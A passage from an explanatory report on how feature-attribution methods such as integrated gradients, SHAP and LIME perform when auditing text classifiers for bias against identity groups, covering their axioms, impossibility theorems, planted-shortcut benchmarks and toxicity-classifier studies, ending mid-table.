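A method that counts only direct influence would report 0.1. In tests on Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters, CAGE improved faithfulness scores by up to 40% on average. Its drawbacks for a bias audit are that its scores have no sign and that it assumes influences simply multiply along a path.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) scores each step of a model's reasoning by how it affects the probability of what comes later. The number of runs needed grows only in proportion to the number of steps. An auditor can use the scores to find which step led to the label, then check whether that step refers to a person's religion or origin.

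Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network. Nguyen found that integrated gradients is unreliable for these models because the choice of parts changes along the path from the baseline and the scores no longer add up to the change in output. Keeping the same choice of parts along the path reduced the error substantially.

The most direct approach is to delete the word and rerun the model's reasoning from the start. This accounts for every way the word can affect the label. The reasoning usually varies between runs, so the auditor has to run the document many times with and without the word and compare how often each version is labeled "suspect". If each version is labeled "suspect" about half the time, chance alone can produce a difference of 0.2 between the two rates with 50 runs of each. Detecting a difference of 0.07 takes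 about 400 runs of each version, for one word in one document. This is practical for a few identity terms chosen in advance, but not for every word in a large collection.

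## What mathematics says a word score can prove

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values can give the same word three different scores, and there is no list of true scores to check them against. Experiments are also hard to interpret, because if an auditor deletes the highest-scoring words and the output barely changes, the scores may be wrong, the classifier may be behaving oddly, or it may be reacting to the damaged text. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) could not think of a test that separates these causes, so in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* they started from axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution method should have, and designed integrated gradients to satisfy them.

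### What each axiom gives an auditor

| Axiom | Requirement | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | A word that never affects the output scores zero | A non-zero score proves that the classifier reacts to the word in some context |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output for the text minus the output for the baseline | Each score is a share of a known total, and nothing is left out |
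| Sensitivity | If the text and the baseline differ in one word and the outputs differ, that word scores above or below zero | The effect of a one-word change cannot go unreported |
| Symmetry | Two words with interchangeable roles get the same score | Unequal scores for "Muslim" and "Jewish" in one text come from the classifier, not the method |
| Linearity | If a classifier averages two models, its scores average theirs | The auditor can score the parts of a combined system separately |
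| Implementation invariance | Two programs with the same outputs get the same scores | A vendor cannot change the scores by rewriting the code |
| Consistency | If a new version responds to a word at least as strongly in every context, the word's score does not fall | A lower score after retraining proves that the word's effect fell in some context |

Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy all seven properties, and integrated gradients satisfy all but consistency. Plain gradients fail sensitivity because of saturation. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fail implementation invariance, so two networks that give the same output for every input can still get different scores.

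The dummy axiom works in only one direction. A word that the classifier ignores must score zero, but a word that scores zero may still matter. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of "suspect":

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.30 |
| "Muslim" only | 0.50 |
| "attack" only | 0.60 |
| both | 0.40 |

"Muslim" raises the output by 0.20 on its own and lowers it by 0.20 next to "attack", so its Shapley value is zero. Yet deleting it from the full text raises the output from 0.40 to 0.60, which is enough to flag the writer. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves more generally that exact Shapley values can be zero for features that matter to a prediction and non-zero for features that don't.

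### Two unique methods that disagree

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy completeness, consistency and a rule that absent words score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients is the only method that follows a single path from baseline to text and preserves symmetry. The two methods can still disagree. Suppose a classifier's output equals the smaller of two word counts, and a text contains "Muslim" once and "attack" three times. Starting from zero counts, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to "Muslim", while Shapley values split it equally between the two words. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

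Both proofs can hold because each compares a method only with certain other methods. Shapley values average over many paths, so the proof about single paths does not cover them. Sarpong and Commey point out that every uniqueness proof for integrated gradients fixes the type of method and the path in advance. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects the completeness and sensitivity axioms as too restrictive and keeps only linearity.

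A more practical problem with the Shapley proof is that the auditor has to choose how to turn the classifier into a function that assigns an output to each set of words. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that the conditional version of this function breaks the dummy axiom when the axiom is applied to the classifier. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes, and it ignored seven of the ten features, but the conditional version gave those seven non-zero scores. They warn that in a fairness analysis this could lead people to believe that a model uses a feature it ignores.

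### The impossibility theorems

Auditors usually want to know what would happen if the input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied questions of this kind, such as whether the output would rise if a feature increased slightly, or whether the output reacts to the feature at all near the current input. They considered every rule that answers such a question from the scores alone, for example "yes if the score is above 0.1". For any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients, they proved that

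specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the lowest probability, over all possible models, of answering "yes" when "yes" is true. Specificity is the lowest probability of answering "no" when "no" is true. If a rule has at least a 0.9 probability of detecting any model that reacts to the feature, it can guarantee at most a 0.1 probability of clearing a model that doesn't react. A coin weighted to come up "yes" nine times in ten gives the same guarantees without examining the model.

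A model with one feature shows why. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal the output minus the average output over the baseline. If the output is 0.5 and the average is 0.3, the score is 0.2, whether the output is rising, falling or flat at the current input. Linearity, in the form Bilodeau and colleagues use, extends this to models that add up a separate function for each feature, by requiring each feature to get the score its function would get alone. They can then build a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score by adjusting its outputs further away.

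The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, with part of the baseline outside that range. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes piecewise linear functions. Neural networks meet this condition, but logistic regression doesn't, and you can tell how it behaves from its weights.

The continuity assumption limits what the theorem means for text. It fits the numbers in a token's embedding, but few auditors ask what happens if one of those numbers rises slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a feature that records whether a word is present has only two.

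A similar problem arises when words interact. In the earlier example, "Muslim" had a Shapley value of 0.20 because it added nothing without "attack" and 0.40 with it. Effects of 0.40 without "attack" and 0.00 with it, or of 0.60 and −0.20, would give the same score. In these three cases, deleting "Muslim" from the full text would lower the output by 0.40, leave it unchanged or raise it by 0.20. The problem is worse in longer texts because the effect of deleting one word from the full text has a weight of only 1/n in the Shapley formula, or 5% for a text of 20 words.

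The theorem covers the worst case, and the scoring methods might work better on real classifiers. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. They tested no text classifiers, so other experiments are needed to measure the problem for words.

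*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related result from a different starting point. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the prediction alone does not. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative once the depth is limited. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative if the slope is bounded and cannot change too quickly. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. These proofs also assume continuous features. Any real tree has a limited depth, so an auditor who knows the limit can learn more from the scores than one who doesn't.

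### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues offer a simple way around their own theorem, which is to run the model on changed inputs and look at the outputs. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and the auditor wants to detect an effect of at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. Testing n random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects the effect with probability

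1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features can act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features would need roughly 20,000 runs for a probability of over 90%.

Questions about words often take less computation to answer. To learn whether replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" changes the output for a particular letter, the auditor runs the classifier twice. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same text, the answer is exact. Comparing six religions in 1,000 letters that each name one of them takes 6,000 runs, about as many as LIME often uses on one or two letters.

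Direct queries test only the changes an auditor thinks to try. An auditor who swaps one religion for another in a text will not discover that the classifier reacts to "remittance". Attribution scores are more useful for finding such words because they cover every word in the text, and the auditor can then test each suspicious word directly.

### What is proved about LIME on text

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, calculated the scores that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows. The results are reassuring for simple classifiers. If the output is 1 when one particular word is present and 0 otherwise, that word scores 1 and every other word scores 0. If the output is 1 only when several words are present together, each of them scores clearly above zero and the rest score close to zero. With equally weighted copies of a long text, their formulas give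 each required word about 0.5 when there are two and about 0.3 when there are three.

For a linear model that uses TF-IDF values, they found

LIME score ≈ 1.36 × weight × TF-IDF value

A word with a weight of 1.4 and a value of 0.3 contributes 0.42 to the model's output, but LIME gives it about 0.57. LIME's score is about a third higher because the software rescales each document's values to a standard length, so deleting some words raises the values of the others. This increases every word's score by about the same factor, so the ranking does not change. With plain counts, as in the toy toxicity classifier, LIME recovers the exact contributions to the log-odds. However, most users apply LIME to probabilities, which the sigmoid function makes non-linear.

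LIME's word scores provably converge as the number of copies grows, but the proof requires too many copies to certify a real audit. The number that guarantees accurate scores grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and includes a factor of e^(10/ν²), where ν controls how fast a copy's weight falls as it loses words. At the default ν of 0.25, that factor alone exceeds 10^69. In experiments, scores from LIME's usual 5,000 copies matched the predicted scores well, so the proof far overstates how many copies are needed.

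The choice of ν matters more. In one restaurant review, the word "came" had a negative score at ν = 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose ν, so an auditor should check that an identity term keeps its sign across several values before reporting its direction. Their results also don't cover the step where LIME selects a few words to show, and none are specific to transformers.

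### Baselines and unnatural sentences

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings for text, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. But people who complain of discrimination usually mean that someone from another group would have fared better, and a comparison with all-zero embeddings doesn't test that. An auditor can test it by using as the baseline the same text with "Christian" in place of the original group word. Only one word then differs, so by completeness its score is the entire difference in output, which is also the result of the counterfactual swap.

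LIME damages a text far more than occlusion does, because it deletes a random number of words from each copy, on average about half of the distinct words. "Thanks for standing up for my gay friend when that idiot started on him" might become "for for my gay friend that him". At the default setting, a copy that loses half its words still has half the weight of the original. A network's output on such fragments may have little to do with how it handles real comments. Sundararajan and colleagues are less concerned about this for linear and logistic models, which cannot produce strange interactions when a word disappears.

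The following two classifiers show how much can depend on such texts. Suppose "Muslim" and "mosque" always occur together in the letters an agency receives.

| Words present | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "Muslim" only (never occurs) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| "mosque" only (never occurs) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For any real letter, classifiers A and B give the same output. With the empty text as the baseline, "Muslim" has a Shapley value of 0.50 in A and zero in B. An auditor who looked only at identity terms would fail A and pass B, though no applicant could tell them apart. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for two numerical features that are always equal, where an auditor can infer nothing about the outputs on real data from SHAP values.

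Chance can decide which of these classifiers the developer ends up with. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that if two correlated features are equally useful, retraining with a different random seed reverses their ranking half the time. An audit that flags a proxy only when it outranks the other feature would then have a 50% chance of flagging it. They propose averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting such features as tied. The averages describe the training procedure, but a complaint about the deployed classifier concerns a single model, which its own scores still describe.

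### A high score with little unfairness

Suppose a toxicity classifier reads "My Muslim neighbour keeps shouting at the children", and the auditor tries other versions:

| Version | Output |
|---|---|
| "My Muslim neighbour" | 0.45 |
| "My Christian neighbour" | 0.40 |
| "My neighbour" | 0.25 |

Occlusion gives "Muslim" a score of 0.20. But swapping in "Christian" changes the output by only 0.05, because the classifier reacts to any mention of religion. The two numbers are related:

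change under swap = score of "Muslim" − score of "Christian"

when both scores measure the change from the version with neither word. A score for one group's term therefore cannot reveal individual unfairness without the matching score for another group's term.

The relation also means that a word can score zero even when the classifier is unfair. If "My neighbour" and "My Muslim neighbour" both get 0.45 and "My Christian neighbour" gets 0.25, then "Muslim" scores zero. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" still lowers the output by 0.20, because the classifier lowers its output for Christians but not for Muslims.

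A small change in score under a swap can still change the decision. With a threshold of 0.42, the website in the original example would flag the comment about the Muslim neighbour and pass the one about the Christian. If Muslims mention their religion more often than Christians do, a penalty on all religious words will also affect Muslims more often.

### Unfairness with a score of zero

Now take a logistic regression that looks for benefit fraud in applicants' letters. Its intercept is −1.0, "mosque" has a weight of +1.5, and every other word, including "Muslim", has a weight of zero. A letter that mentions a mosque gets a probability of 0.62 and the agency investigates the applicant. Any other letter gets 0.27 and passes. Suppose that, among honest applicants, 30% of Muslims and 1% of others mention a mosque:

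| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attribution score of "Muslim" | 0 |
| Change when "Christian" replaces "Muslim" | 0 |
| False positive rate for Muslims | 30% |
| False positive rate for others | 1% |

The classifier passes both tests of the identity term, but its error rates differ by 29 percentage points between groups. The word score correctly shows that the classifier does not use the word "Muslim", but the applicants' religion affects their letters in other ways.

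Fairness through unawareness, the practice of keeping sensitive features out of a model to prevent discrimination, is known to fail when other features predict the same labels. If past investigators targeted Muslims, the labels in the training data will reflect that. A developer can remove "Muslim" from the vocabulary, but "mosque" still helps to predict those labels, so training gives it weight. Removing the identity term can also make the bias harder to find, because it removes the word an auditor would look for.

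Some tools test for bias using the same assumption. *Reducing Unintended Bias of ML Models on Tabular and Textual Data* (Alves, Amblard et al., 2021) describes FixOut, which lists the features with the highest scores and labels a model unfair if any of them is sensitive. Otherwise, it labels the model fair and leaves it unchanged. The fraud classifier would pass if the list of sensitive words contained only the names of religions. When a model fails, FixOut trains several versions that each leave out some or all of the listed sensitive words, then averages their outputs. On a hate speech classifier, this moved one racial slur from 7th to 55th place in the ranking and two variants from 12th to 29th and from 14th to 30th. The new model relies less on those three words, but this does not establish that its errors fall more equally on different groups.

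A full list of scores would expose the fraud classifier's bias, because "mosque" would be at the top. The list would help much less if the effect came from many words. Fifteen words with a weight of 0.1 each add the same 1.5 to the score of a letter that contains them all, but none would stand out. In that case, the auditor would need to know or estimate each applicant's religion and compare error rates between groups to find the 29-point gap.

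## Tests on classifiers with a known, planted bias

When an attribution method gives "mosque" a high score in a transformer, the auditor has no true score to compare it with. Researchers therefore plant the bias themselves. They build training data with a known decisive word, train a classifier on that data, and check whether the attribution method ranks the word at the top.

### How to plant a shortcut

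Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out a widely cited version of this test. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but would fail on slightly different texts. For example, sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews learn to ignore most of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The test has six steps:

1. Choose the type of shortcut.
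2. Copy texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions, and label each copy as the shortcut dictates. Add the copies to the original data, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another of the same kind on the original data.
4. Run both models on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. Score the tokens in these texts with each attribution method.
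6. Count how often the shortcut tokens come out on top.

Step 4 confirms that the bias is present. The models trained on the enlarged data classified at least 99.7% of the new texts correctly, while those trained on the original data classified 50% correctly, which is chance. So nothing else in these texts predicts the label, and the models trained on the enlarged data must be using the planted tokens. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

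Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut, using made-up tokens that occur nowhere in the original data. In the simplest, a single token determines the class. In the second, that token counts only if a second token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the class. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens alone into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither token was enough by itself to predict the class.

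They planted each shortcut in three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, averaging 20 tokens; whole film reviews, about ten times as long; and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The models were BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text token by token.

### Which methods found the planted tokens

The main measure is precision, the share of planted tokens that a method ranks first (for a one-token shortcut) or in the top two (for a two-token shortcut). In a 20-token sentence, a random ranking would put a single planted token first 5% of the time. The table gives precision averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

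| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 (0.87–1.00) | 0.61 (0.37–1.00) |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.83 (0.59–1.00) | 0.85 (0.66–1.00) |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.65 (0.47–0.99) | 0.84 (0.71–1.00) |
| Input times gradient | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.82 (0.35–1.00) |
| Gradient, mean | 0.42 (0.38–0.45) | 0.35 (0.20–0.60) |

The best method for BERT was one of the worst for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because part of each vector passes through every layer unchanged. LIME was the only method to average above 0.8 on both models, so it is a reasonable choice for an auditor who doesn't know what kind of network a vendor uses.

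Small settings, such as how a word's gradient is reduced to a single number, mattered as much as the choice of method. Positive and negative values cancel in the mean but not in the L2 norm, so a gradient of (0.3, −0.4) has a mean of −0.05 and a norm of 0.5. Because the norm has no sign, an auditor who uses it to find a word still has to delete the word and see how the prediction changes to learn which class it favors.

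The precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. With a single planted token in whole film reviews, precision on BERT was 0.99 with a baseline of mask tokens, 0.59 with all-zero embeddings, and 0.28 with the filler token that software uses to make texts equally long. Taking 1,000 steps instead of 100 changed little. LIME worked better with more copies of each text. On toxicity comments, it found a single planted token in BERT 67% of the time with 100 copies and 98% of the time with 1,000.

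A method that passes the simplest test can still fail a slightly harder one. Input times gradient found every planted token in the LSTM on all three datasets, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the token affected the decision only if a second token appeared elsewhere in a film review. Many real biases probably depend on other words in this way. For example, a classifier might count "Muslim" against a writer only when it appears near certain other words.

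These results are from 2021, each comes from a single training run, and BERT is far smaller than many current classifiers. The ranking may not carry over to newer models, but auditors can still use the procedure on them. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran a similar test using pairs of sentences that differ in one known way, but applied SHAP to internal features of a small GPT-2 model rather than to words. The scores identified the features behind an inserted sentiment signal fairly well (an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance) but not those behind a deleted one (0.52). If the same holds for words, an auditor could easily miss a classifier that penalizes people for leaving something out, such as a customary greeting.

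### Gendered sentences

Unlike made-up tokens, the word "she" appears millions of times in a pre-trained model's training data. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) therefore used gendered words as the planted signal in *GECOBench*. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular classic books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat" becomes "He loves to spend time with his favorite cat". The classifier must label each sentence as female, male or non-binary. The three versions differ only in their gendered words, so a model that ignored those words would give all three the same label and be right a third of the time.

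The dataset, called GECO, has two variants. In one, all gendered words change. In the other, only words that refer to the subject of the sentence change, so "aunt" stays the same when "she" becomes "he". The second variant is harder because the model has to distinguish the subject's gender from that of other people in the sentence.

Each method is scored by the share of its total attribution that falls on the altered words. "She" and "her" are two of the nine words in the sentence about the cat, so a method that weighted every word equally would get 0.22. Most methods stayed below 0.25 on the harder variant, although the fine-tuned BERT models classified at least 90% of the sentences correctly. The methods often exceeded 0.25 on the easier variant. Integrated gradients did best on BERT throughout. No method beat a simple calculation that ignores the model and scores each word by how its TF-IDF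 value varies with the label.

Wilming and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to pre-training. They compared BERT models in which different parts had been trained on GECO. Training the embeddings as well as the final layer raised accuracy on the easier variant only from 98.7% to 99.8%, but it increased the share of attribution on the gendered words. For most methods, that share was much higher in a small network with one attention layer, trained only on GECO. In one sentence, input times gradient gave a high score to "she" in one BERT model and to the name "Bella" in another. "Bella" appears in all three versions of the sentence, so it cannot help to tell them apart, but BERT presumably learned in pre-training that Bella is a woman's name.

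It is less clear that the score for "Bella" is a mistake. Suppose the name raises the probability of "female" from 0.02 to 0.10 when the rest of the sentence is male. The classifier still answers correctly, but the name does affect its output, and a faithful method has to show that. The GECO measure would count the score as an error because its correct answer is based on the data rather than on what the model does. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot tell whether such scores reflect real bias in the model or some other artefact.

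The pre-training explanation also has gaps. On the easier variant, BERT did worse when all its layers were fine-tuned on GECO than when only the embeddings and final layer were, even though more training on balanced data should have removed more of the old associations. The small network also differs from BERT in depth and size, which could make it easier to explain.

### Favorite words and positions

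Some attribution methods favor certain positions or words even when the text contains nothing to find. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, showed this using data with no planted bias. They made texts of 20 random tokens, such as full stops and commas, and labeled them at random. They trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT ten times each on 8,000 of these texts, then recorded which token each attribution method ranked first in 1,000 test texts. An unbiased method should rank each position first about 5% of the time.

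The table shows how unevenly the results were spread, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. The position figures come from texts of full stops and commas. The word figures come from texts that contained each of a set of punctuation marks once.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
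| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favored the start of the text. Averaged over all methods, this newer model's position bias was lower than BERT's or the same, but its word bias was higher on all three artificial datasets.

At least some of this bias must come from the methods, because they produced different patterns for the same networks. Some of it may be faithful, since a network that has learned nothing useful still produces probabilities, and these may depend more on the first token than on the others.

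The plain gradient did badly here, while its L2 norm did best on BERT in the planted-token tests. A likely reason is that a planted token gives the gradient a strong signal, which outweighs any preference for a position. Kamp and colleagues found something similar in real language. They trained the models to recognize causal statements and tested them on texts made of three such sentences, in every possible order. The models were almost always right, and the top-ranked word came from each of the three positions nearly equally often. For ModernBERT, the distance from an even spread was 0.01 with LIME and 0.11 with SHAP. For BERT, the top-ranked word came from the last sentence slightly more often.

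Weak signals are common in bias audits, and identity terms often appear in the same position in each text. If many applicants begin a letter with "As a Muslim woman", an explanation method that favors early tokens will make the classifier look more biased than it is. The auditor can check for this by moving the phrase to the end of the letter and scoring it again.

Two standard tests of faithfulness did not detect the problem. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the top-scoring words are deleted, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. On the random texts, both were close to zero for every method, because the networks' output hardly changed no matter which words were removed.

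### Explanations of texts about men and women

If explanations are less faithful for texts about women than for texts about men, an audit will miss more of the bias against women. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in four datasets: the two variants of GECO; 1,675 pairs of sentences that do or do not express a gender stereotype; and the records of 6,172 US defendants, turned into short texts for predicting reoffending. They applied six attribution methods to five language models and assessed the explanations with seven measures. Four of these measure faithfulness, and the others measure how stable an explanation is and how few words it relies on.

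They trained each model five times and also trained two of them from scratch on GECO alone, which gave 5,040 comparisons between men and women. The difference was statistically significant in 72.4% of them, where chance alone would produce about 5%. In 54.8%, it was also at least 0.2 standard deviations. That threshold is low. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.2 means a random text from the favored group scores higher than a random text from the other group 56% of the time instead of 50%.

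The share of comparisons above this threshold ranged from 49% for integrated gradients to 60% for integrated gradients multiplied by the input, with SHAP at 59% and LIME at 57%. For models trained only on GECO, more than 80% of the comparisons were still significant. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that biased pre-training data cannot be the whole cause and that the attribution methods contribute.

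There is another possible cause, because in GECO gender is the label. Suppose a classifier answers "male" unless it sees a female word:

| Text | Probability of the correct class | After deleting the pronoun | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She" version | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| "He" version | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

An explanation that highlights the pronoun scores 0.85 for the woman and 0.05 for the man. No other explanation could do much better for the man, since the classifier can predict "male" without any particular word. The gap comes from the classifier, and training the classifier from scratch would not prevent it. This source would also explain why the direction of the faithfulness gaps depended more on the model than on the method.

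The results for defendants are less open to this objection, because gender has only a weak influence on the label there. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency still differed significantly in 63% of the comparisons, although male and female defendants' records also differ in other ways. The best evidence against the methods themselves comes from RoBERTa, the largest model, on GECO. Its LIME and SHAP explanations almost always differed between men and women in how many words they relied on, while its gradient-based explanations rarely did. An auditor should therefore measure faithfulness separately for each group, and use more than one measure before concluding that the explanations for one group are worse.

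### When methods disagree about a text

In an example from Bastings and colleagues, four methods scored the word "eastwood" in a film review sentence. The gradient's L2 norm ranked it highest, input times gradient and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that actors' names affected the classifier's decisions could not tell from these rankings whether they did.

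Such disagreement is normal. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on an LSTM that sorts news by topic, using the 11 highest-ranked words in each text, about a quarter of its length. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words held the same rank in both lists. This measure is strict, since two identical lists would score zero if the first word of one were moved to the end. But even when order was ignored, gradient and input times gradient, which are closely related, shared only 61% of their top words. Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had often encountered such disagreements. In a separate study, 86% of the answers about how to resolve them were either a rule of thumb, such as trusting a favorite method, or "I don't know."

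Much of the disagreement between methods disappears once the auditor checks what each score measures. Occlusion and Shapley values, for example, measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods use the same baseline, path and way of removing words. Signs can also mislead, because a word with the lowest signed score may push strongly against the predicted class, and an unsigned method is then right to rank it near the top. This could reconcile three of the four results for "eastwood".

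Even if the methods do measure the same thing, a majority vote among them can reject the one that works. With planted tokens on BERT, input times gradient and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline had identical precision in all nine tests, averaging 0.44, and the mean gradient was no better. A vote among these three and the L2 norm would often have rejected the L2 norm, the only method that worked. Kamp and colleagues found some support for voting, because in their random texts the method that differed most from the others in the positions it favored was always the most biased one. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of satellite images, treats strong disagreement as a reason for further checks but notes that methods in close agreement can all be wrong.

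Two classifiers can also make the same predictions but have different explanations for them. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models on 20 tabular datasets, not on text. In 76.8% of the pairs with matching predictions, the two models had different top-three features. For example, sex could be among the top three in a logistic regression but not in a model made of decision trees, so an audit would flag only the logistic regression. Both explanations may be accurate, since models can reach the same answer in different ways. An audit of one version of a classifier is therefore weak evidence about the version that replaces it.

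For a single word in a single text, the auditor can usually settle the matter by replacing the word and running the classifier again.

### How real bias differs from planted bias

A planted token determines the label every time, whereas just over half of the Wikipedia comments containing "gay" were toxic. Planted tokens are also far more common. Bastings and colleagues put the shortcut in a sixth of their training texts, while about 0.5% of the Wikipedia comments contained "gay". A method that finds a token that determines the label may therefore still miss a word that slightly influences many decisions. Sarpong and Commey note that the planted shortcut has to resemble the bias the auditor is worried about. Success with single tokens, for example, is not evidence that a method can detect bias against a dialect. Finding a planted word also doesn't show that scores rise and fall with measured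 unfairness, which requires a different kind of test.

The researcher also knows how many tokens to look for and recognizes them at once. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the researcher lacks that knowledge, though they used images instead of text. They added a hospital's tag to X-rays of young children's hands, so that a model for estimating bone age learned to rely on the tag. Then they measured how closely each explanation resembled a correct one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where two random images score close to zero.

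On tagged X-rays, the four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But when the researchers applied the methods to a normal model that did not use the tag, the scores were still 0.46 to 0.61. The methods highlighted the tag in both cases, so an auditor could easily have concluded that the normal model used it too. Precision on planted tokens cannot reveal this error, because it is not measured on a model that ignores them. A text auditor can add this check by scoring the same tokens in the model trained on the original data.

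The methods had trouble detecting a blurred background as the planted signal, even when the researchers knew about it. Adebayo's team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had not heard about a possible planted signal did not clearly reject the flawed model with any type of explanation. Those who had heard about it rejected the model only when the explanation came from a method that tests for concepts the user names in advance, and not when it came from feature attribution.

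*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations can reveal signals nobody suspected. Such signals may also be easier to spot in text than in images, since a reader who sees "Muslim" at the top of a list of influential words can find it suspicious without being warned. But the word has to appear in the texts the auditor examines, and a random sample of 1,000 Wikipedia comments has about a 48% chance of not containing "Mexican".

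## Identity words in toxicity and hate speech classifiers

Researchers use planted tokens to test whether an attribution method can find a known bias. In toxicity classifiers, they found an unplanted bias that made the classifiers flag harmless sentences for naming a group. The first studies used invented sentences. Later studies also used attribution scores to trace the errors to particular words and to retrain the models.

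### Template sentences

After Dixon and colleagues noticed the high toxicity score for "I am a gay man", they built a test to measure the problem for many groups. They chose 51 identity terms by hand and put each one into the same set of templates. Some templates were harmless, such as "I am a … person, ask me anything", and others were toxic, such as "I hate all …". This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The sentences for any two groups differ only in the identity term, so a difference in error rates must come from how the classifier responds to that term.

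False positive rates varied widely between identity terms. Adding harmless Wikipedia passages to rebalance the training data cut the total false positive gap by 29%, while adding random passages raised it by 5%. AUC rose only slightly, so judging by AUC alone would underestimate the improvement.

The team had to balance the harmless passages by length as well as by identity term, because toxic comments tend to be short. Error rates are probably higher on template sentences than on real comments, because template sentences are also short and contain few other words that could outweigh the identity term. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) later built a large test set of real online comments that crowdworkers had labeled for references to identity.

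Dixon's team worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service that launched in 2017. By 2021 it handled about 500 million requests a day, according to the news site OODA Loop. The team's 2017 paper covers a research model trained on Wikipedia comments and does not mention Perspective, though some researchers have since described it as a test of the service. Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers no help with moving to a replacement. Websites that switch will have to test the new classifier from scratch.

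### Nine classifiers in three languages

The European Union's rights agency ran a broader test of the same kind for FRA's *Bias in Algorithms* (2022). Companies own most moderation models and do not open them to outside testing, so the researchers built their own from public collections of labeled social media posts. Their results show how such classifiers can behave, but they are not findings about any website's system. The team built three types of classifier in each of English, German and Italian:

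- a logistic regression on word counts
- a neural network with word embeddings, which are vectors from earlier training that place related words close together
- a fine-tuned language model, with versions of BERT performing best.

Filling nine templates with identity terms, verbs and adjectives produced over 7,300 English sentences and twice as many in German and in Italian, where the terms have masculine and feminine forms. The table gives the predicted probability, in percent, that a simple statement of religion is offensive.

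| Sentence | Mean of three models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
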